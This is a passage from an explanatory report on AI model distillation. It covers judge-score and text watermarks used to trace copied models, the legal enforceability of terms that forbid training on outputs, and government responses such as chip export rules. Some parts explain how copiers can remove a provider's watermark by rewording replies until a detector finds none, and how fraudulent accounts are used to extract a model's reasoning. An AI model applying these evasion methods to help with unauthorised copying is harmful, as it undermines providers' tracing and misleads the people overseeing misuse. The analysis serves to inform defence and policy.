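A text watermark can't carry over to a student that uses the teacher only as a judge, because the student never trains on the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the watermark in the judge's scores instead. The provider picks several features that can vary among good answers, such as quotation mark style or whether a program solves a problem top-down or bottom-up, and secretly chooses one option to favor for each. When an answer is good enough and shows one of these features, the judge raises or lowers its score by 5% of the scale, depending on which option it uses. Reinforcement learning then pushes the student toward the favored options.

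With one feature at a time, trained students moved toward the secret preference by 6 to 65 percentage points, depending on the student and the test. Marking the scores changed the students' accuracy by −0.3 to +2.1 points. Li and colleagues then checked for the pattern by ranking each suspect against a fixed pool of models not trained on the marked scores. The test flagged all eight students trained on marked scores and none of 40 others.

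Such a judge gives ordinary customers slightly wrong grades. It can reverse the order of two answers whose grades differ by up to 10% of the scale, which matters to customers who use it to choose between similar answers. The test also needs at least 100 reference models to reach a p-value below 1% by Li and colleagues' formula, and it is reliable only if the suspect model would have resembled them had it not been copied from the judge.

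### How a copier can lose the mark

A token watermark is a set of preferences for particular words in particular places, so rewording breaks it. Anthropic says that light editing probably leaves some of its watermark in place, but replacing every word removes it. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) describes ways to remove a watermark from the collected replies before a student model trains on them. Jiang's rewording experiments suggest that removing it would cost the copier little.

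Rewording millions of replies costs some money, and a copier may not bother. Developers dilute the marked text anyway when they combine it with data from other sources. Later training weakens the mark further. When Sander and colleagues trained a marked student further on human-written text, the average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models lost a learned watermark under ordinary fine-tuning, but it measured whether the models still wrote marked text, a less sensitive test.

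The same paper found that students need a lot of data to learn watermarks that barely change the teacher's choices. That is a problem for tracing copies with a watermark like Claude's, which customers can't notice. Anthropic also says the watermark is sparse in code, because most code has to be exact, and code was much of what MiniMax and Moonshot allegedly collected. The published work therefore suggests that the watermarks that affect customers least are also the hardest to find in a student.

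Tracing has an advantage over output-level defenses because the watermark key is secret. A copier can test its student to see whether it has beaten antidistillation sampling, but it can't tell whether a watermark is gone without the key or access to the provider's detector. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic currently limits detector access to eligible organisations such as regulators, researchers and the press, and plans to expand it. A copier with access could reword replies until the detector found no watermark. A provider could avoid this by using a separate secret mark to trace copies.

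Some suspected copies can't be tested, because a company may use them only internally or inside a product that returns too little text to score. But the companies accused of the largest campaigns often publish their models' parameters, so a provider can run the more sensitive test on those models without asking anyone. The test works only for replies that the provider marked. Claude's watermark covers models launched since 2 August 2026 and is still being added to older ones, so it can't show whether a model learned from the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

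### What a match proves

Suppose a provider tests a rival's model and gets a p-value of one in a million. The test has then shown that marked text almost certainly influenced the model. It hasn't shown how the text got there, and there are several innocent routes:

- The developer trained on web pages that contain marked text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could carry the mark after Claude translates or tidies it.
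- The developer paid people to write training examples, and some of them used the provider's model without saying so.
- The developer downloaded a public dataset that someone else had made with the provider's model.

More models will pick up watermarks innocently. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed the same EU code on marking as Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* Each provider has its own key, so one company's mark shouldn't set off another's test, but a model trained on recent web text may pick up all of them. A provider would then need to show that a suspect carries more of its mark than similar models that learned only from the open web, instead of comparing it with models that never saw marked text. Li and colleagues similarly compare suspects with a pool.

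Someone could also fake evidence of copying. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* shows that a model can learn to write text with another model's watermark. The paper discusses how this could make a provider look responsible for harmful text, but someone could also use it to plant a provider's watermark in a dataset that a rival is likely to train on.

To find out who took the text, the provider needs records of accounts, payments and requests. Giving each customer a separate key would help, since a match would point to the accounts that received text marked with that key, though a proxy service might have resold the replies. Anthropic says Claude's watermark carries no information about the user or organisation, which protects customers' privacy but makes the mark less useful for tracing. A statistical test can't show whether the copying was forbidden, because that depends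 on the terms that applied to whoever took the text.

### Tracing compared with weakening the student

Tracing doesn't reduce what an attacker gains from copying a model. In Libon and colleagues' framework, a watermark gives the attacker the extra task of evading detection, but one who doesn't mind being found can skip it and keep the whole benefit. Customers lose less with a mark like Claude's than with most output-level defenses, but about as much with a fingerprint like the one Xu and colleagues tested.

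A mark that survives in only one of three copied models still identifies that one, whereas an output-level defense does almost nothing against an attacker who gets around it. But a match is useful only if a court, a government or a business partner will act on it, and it can be found only after the copied model exists, perhaps after its developer has published its parameters.

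## Contract terms that forbid training on outputs, and their enforcement

A provider that proves a rival trained on its outputs must also show that the rival broke a rule. Distillation itself is not illegal, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), so the rule usually comes from the provider's terms of service, the contract that customers accept when they open an account.

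### What the clauses forbid

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, collected the main providers' clauses in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). The table gives each version's wording and date. Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion 3 are open-weight models, so their terms come as a licence with the download.

| Company and product | Version | Users may not use the service or its outputs to | What the clause covers |
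|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT models | March 2023 | "develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Competing models |
| Google, Gemini API | February 2025 | "develop models that compete with the Services" | Competing models |
| Anthropic, Claude (consumer terms) | May 2024 | develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" | Competing products, perhaps all training |
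| Microsoft, Copilot | July 2024 | "create, train or improve (directly or indirectly) any other AI service" | All other AI services |
| Meta, Llama 2 | July 2023 | "improve any other large language model" | All other language models |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | July 2024 | "create or improve any foundational generative AI model" | All other general-purpose generative models |

OpenAI's later terms keep the ban on competing models and also forbid users to get around rate limits or protective measures.

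The wording matters to developers who train a small PDF-to-text model on a commercial model's outputs. Under OpenAI's clause, they can argue that a PDF converter doesn't compete with OpenAI. Under Microsoft's, that argument doesn't help them if they offer the converter as an AI service. Anthropic's clause can mean either that training any model counts as competing or that training is banned only when the resulting model competes. Courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, but a small developer may not want to go to court to settle the meaning.

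The word "compete" is broad when the seller offers a general assistant. The assistant translates, writes code and drafts contracts, so a company that sells a translation model might count as a competitor.

Meta, by contrast, loosened its terms with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. It dropped the ban on using Llama outputs to improve other models and instead required developers to start the name of any derived model with "Llama".

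Some terms also limit who may use the service. Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude, and other American companies have similar rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*. A Chinese developer that opens an account under a false identity therefore breaks the terms with its first request, even if it never trains on the outputs.

### Who is bound, and for how much

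The most direct claim against a copier is breach of contract, and the contract is easy to form. American courts generally enforce terms that users had to click to accept, and generally don't enforce terms that are only linked somewhere on the site. Terms shown beside a sign-in button fall in between. When Henderson and Lemley checked, ChatGPT and Claude both showed their terms at sign-in, and Anthropic made users accept its terms to create an account. It helps providers that anyone who buys access to a large model needs an account. By contrast, Meta lost a contract claim against Bright Data, a company that collected posts from Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could read them without logging in.

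A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a proxy service opens 500 accounts, and a laboratory pays the service for access and trains a model on the replies. The service agreed to the provider's terms, but the laboratory may not have. The provider can sue the service, probably for giving false identities, but the service may have few assets and can open new accounts. A developer who buys stored conversations or downloads a public dataset may not have agreed to the terms either. Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies generally let users share outputs, so even a user who runs queries on behalf of a copier may not have broken the terms.

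A provider that proves a breach also has to show what it lost. This is hard because the copier paid for the replies and the provider doesn't claim to own them. In a 2024 case, a federal court held that X couldn't show an injury from the copying of posts that belonged to its users. Lawyers cited by Hindustan Times think American companies could point to lost sales, because distillation lets a rival build a competing model at lower cost. To put a figure on those losses, a provider would have to separate the sales it lost because the rival trained on its outputs from those it would have lost anyway. It would need to know how good the rival's model would have been without the outputs, and nobody has measured that for any of the accused companies.

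### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

A copier could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the clause, under a doctrine called preemption. Contract law in the United States is state law, and the federal Copyright Act bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. A clause that controls how people reuse text looks much like such a right. Under this argument, the clause is preempted even though model outputs have no copyright, because Congress left some material free for everyone to use and a private contract would restrict that use.

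The federal appeals courts, each of which sets the law for its own region, disagree about this:

- *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (Seventh Circuit, 1996). A company sold a database of telephone listings under a licence that forbade commercial use. The court enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright. Many courts follow this decision.
- *ML Genius v. Google* (Second Circuit, 2022). Genius, a website where fans write out song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics. The court threw out the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which is the business of copyright law.

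Henderson and Lemley call the Genius case "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation, because a provider would also be using a contract to control copying of text it doesn't own. The law is unsettled in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

A California trial judge, William Alsup, went further in the 2024 case over posts on X. The data company Bright Data had collected public posts and sold them, and X sued for breach of its terms. Alsup asked whether enforcing the terms would obstruct the aims of copyright law, and found that it would for these reasons:

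- Users had given X only a non-exclusive licence to their posts, yet X was trying to exclude everyone else from them.
- The terms would have cancelled fair use, the rule that lets people use copyrighted work for some purposes without permission.
- X would have gained control over material that nobody can own, such as user names and counts of likes.

Henderson and Lemley think this reasoning fits the AI clauses in every respect. *Contractual Override* (2025), an article on contracts that forbid uses that copyright law allows, supports the point about fair use by noting that even a copyright owner's exclusive rights are subject to the exceptions in the Copyright Act.

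The comparison has weaknesses. X's users wrote the posts and X showed them to the public, whereas a provider's model writes each reply, at some expense, for one paying account. Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges. He also said the case didn't involve a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies, so a ban on training might survive in a signed agreement with a large customer, but copiers who use fraudulent accounts don't sign such agreements.

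A provider could instead sell the right to train on its outputs. In most courts, a promise to pay keeps a contract claim from being equivalent to a copyright claim, so the provider could sue a customer for the unpaid fee. The provider could also set a price for honest developers who now have to guess whether their project is allowed. However, Judge Alsup counted X's wish to charge for its data against the company.

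Competition law gives the copier another defense. A provider may generally refuse to serve a rival, and in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* a trial court found it implausible that LinkedIn had broken antitrust law by denying another company access to LinkedIn's data. But judges are warier when a company offers its service to everyone on condition that they don't compete with it. California voids agreements not to compete, and even states that allow them require limits on time and place, which the AI clauses lack. A provider therefore takes less legal risk by closing a rival's account than by suing the rival for training on its outputs.

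### Copyright, trade secrets and computer-access law

Copyright would be the most useful right for a provider because it binds everyone, so a provider that owned its model's text could sue even a laboratory that had bought the text from a reseller. But American copyright protects only work with a human author, as a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. If a customer adds enough of their own writing to qualify for copyright, the customer owns that copyright. Even if a provider did own the text, some lawyers say that a student model learns from it as a writer learns from books, which isn't copying.

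Trade secret law is more likely to protect hidden reasoning than ordinary replies. Replies aren't secret once a provider sends them to any customer who pays, and the law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a standard-form contract can take that freedom away. Providers encrypt the full reasoning, however. Federal law also counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, which might cover someone who opens accounts under false names and tricks the model into writing out its reasoning. Courts would have to decide whether reasoning that a model generates for one request is a trade secret. Just Security calls this a novel question even for systematically extracted outputs.

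The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. Some courts once applied it to people who merely broke a website's terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access doesn't break this law by using that access for a forbidden purpose. An ordinary customer therefore doesn't violate the act by training a competing model. A developer who returns under false names after the provider bans its accounts is in a weaker position, and according to Just Security, a charge of unauthorized access may fit the campaigns that Anthropic described better than a trade-secret charge. Henderson and Lemley consider it a stretch to apply the act to a user who gets hidden reasoning out of a model by clever prompting, because the user only asks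 questions that the model answers.

Providers have tested two other legal theories even less. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but the model reasoning that providers encrypt probably has no copyright, and OpenAI says that the copiers it caught did not break its encryption. Some courts applied trespass to websites around 2000, but California now requires harm to the computers themselves. Alsup let X continue with an amended trespass claim after X alleged that Bright Data's collecting had caused server failures. Distillation campaigns that hide among ordinary customers' requests probably don't cause such harm.

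### Enforcement so far

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no company had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or an injunction in court. That still seems true. In September 2026, Hindustan Times discussed lawsuits by American companies only as a possibility, and there is no public record of a provider suing another developer for training on its outputs. So no court has ruled on one of these clauses, and the arguments about them rely on cases about lyrics, social media posts and telephone listings.

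The lawyers cited in Hindustan Times say that evidence is hard to collect when copying runs through middlemen abroad, and that a long case offers little in such a fast-moving industry. Suing is also risky for providers. Many websites now have terms that forbid AI companies to train on the sites' text, so if a provider persuades a court that such terms are enforceable, website owners can use the ruling against it. If the provider loses, rivals know that they can ignore the clause. As long as nobody sues, the clause still deters cautious companies, which may prefer to avoid a lawsuit even if they expect to win.

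Some developers have followed such rules without a court ruling. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred the company's researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. It is unclear whether contract terms influenced him.

In practice, providers enforce their terms by finding and closing copiers' accounts and by publicly accusing the companies involved. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. An expert quoted in the article said that Anthropic was using litigation to protect a monopoly, but the article describes only a letter, not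 a lawsuit. An accusation can damage a company's reputation and lead to government action even if the provider never proves it in court.

### Government measures and China's response

Governments can act without proving a breach of contract. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. To add an organisation, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens American security or foreign policy. An essay in Just Security proposes listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax first, then, if they carried on, sanctioning the people and proxy services involved, and finally the companies. The essay accepts that listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to escape earlier restrictions.

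American officials have threatened to sanction companies for copying models but had not done so by mid-October. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when copying becomes intellectual-property theft. The September advisory from the American security agencies didn't discuss specific sanctions. Congress is considering sanctions on companies involved in illegal copying, according to Finance.ua's *США обвинили DeepSeek, Alibaba и еще четыре компании в копировании американских ИИ-моделей*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported on 15 October that the government had put no Chinese model company on the Entity List over distillation. The government had added Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, in January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military.

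The strongest measure so far restricts remote access to advanced chips and doesn't mention outputs. The Commerce Department issued the rule on 16 November, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes it. Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The rule doesn't change whether copying is lawful, but it can limit copiers' access to the chips they need for the reinforcement learning that follows distillation.

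Restricting chips may delay Chinese developers more than any contract could. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases, and expects that to stretch to 12 months or more in the worst case, if it loses all its computing access abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai and Moonshot are also dealing with the providers' new safeguards, so it will be hard to separate the effects of the chip restrictions from those of the safeguards.

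The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. A commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Pogled.info's *Китай отхвърли американските обвинения за дестилация на ИИ модели* called them further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power. China also promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations to contain Chinese development, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

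When American officials raised the matter privately at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters, according to Khaleej Times. Bessent also set the line at intellectual-property theft, but some legal specialists think distilling a closed model probably doesn't amount to that. If they are right, China can agree to act against theft and still allow nearly all of what American providers complain about.

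China also has reasons not to ban the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that the government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

### The fairness dispute

The American providers trained their own models on text from millions of websites, often without permission. They argue in court that this is fair use, while their terms forbid others to train on their models' text. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in this. After Anthropic published its accusations in February, Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", according to Just Security.

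Providers reply that they object to the fraudulent accounts and proxies, not to distillation as such. Judge Alsup drew a similar distinction in a June 2025 ruling in a case against Anthropic. He found that training Claude on books was fair use, but that this didn't excuse the company for building a library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion. By the same logic, a copier might be allowed to train on Claude's replies but still be liable for how it obtained them.

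This justifies the bans on fraudulent accounts much better than it justifies the clauses against training competing models. A start-up that opens one account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a small rival model has deceived nobody, but it breaks the clause just as a network of 20,000 false accounts does.

Just Security adds that people who accuse American AI companies of infringement can sue them in American courts, whereas Chinese laboratories are mostly out of reach. It then argues for government action on national security grounds, because Chinese companies' models may reach China's military. If that is the reason, it doesn't matter much whether the providers themselves acted fairly. But the argument supports measures against particular companies, and is no reason to stop a Canadian university or a French start-up from training on the same outputs.

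China has complained since at least July that American companies learn from Chinese models too, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. This case differs from the ones American companies complain about, because Moonshot publishes Kimi's parameters for others to download and build on, and most developers accept distillation of such models. It does show that American developers treat a competitor's outputs as normal training material when the owner doesn't object.

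The clauses can also hinder research. Much of the evidence on distillation comes from academics who trained small models on commercial models' outputs, and a ban on all training contains no exception for them. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, claiming that the researchers had broken the terms by distilling a model. A careful university may tell its researchers not to distill commercial models, but the clauses won't deter a company that is willing to use false accounts. Nvidia, Microsoft and others warned in a July open letter against "sweeping restrictions" on distillation techniques, and asked for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful distillation.

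Legal scholars disagree more about who should fix the problem than about the problem itself. Henderson and Lemley want legislatures to ban particular harmful uses of AI, so that companies don't write the rules themselves. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2025 that Congress criminalise intentional distillation that violates terms of service. That would give every provider's clause the force of criminal law, including the vague ones. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) considers the opposite approach of voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that keep using unenforceable ones. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) proposes a framework to help judges decide, case by case, how to treat contracts that control who may benefit from what an AI system learns.

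### Contract terms compared with technical defenses

Unlike antidistillation sampling, a contract clause does not make outputs less accurate for customers. It restricts only those who want to train on the outputs. A provider can also change a clause quickly.

But a clause deters only copiers who fear the consequences. Suppose a court would award the provider $50 million, and the copier sees a 10% chance of having to pay. The clause adds $5 million to the copier's expected cost. By comparison, a defense that made the copier send four times as many queries would add $2.4 million to the $800,000 campaign assumed earlier. If the copier's money is in a country that won't enforce an American judgment, the chance of paying may be nearer 1%, and the clause adds only $500,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same clause could stop a company in California and hardly affect one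 in Beijing.

Technical defenses, such as hiding the reasoning, work regardless of where the copier is or whether it agreed to the terms. A provider can also close an account without going to court, and the terms help with this because customers can read in them beforehand what will get them banned.

Providers might do better with narrower terms. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to uphold specific terms most often when they have least to do with copying. Bans on false identities, reselling access and extracting hidden reasoning govern how someone uses the service, and honest developers and researchers rarely need to do any of these things. Henderson and Lemley think courts are least likely to enforce a ban on training competing models, which restricts what people do with text they have paid for.
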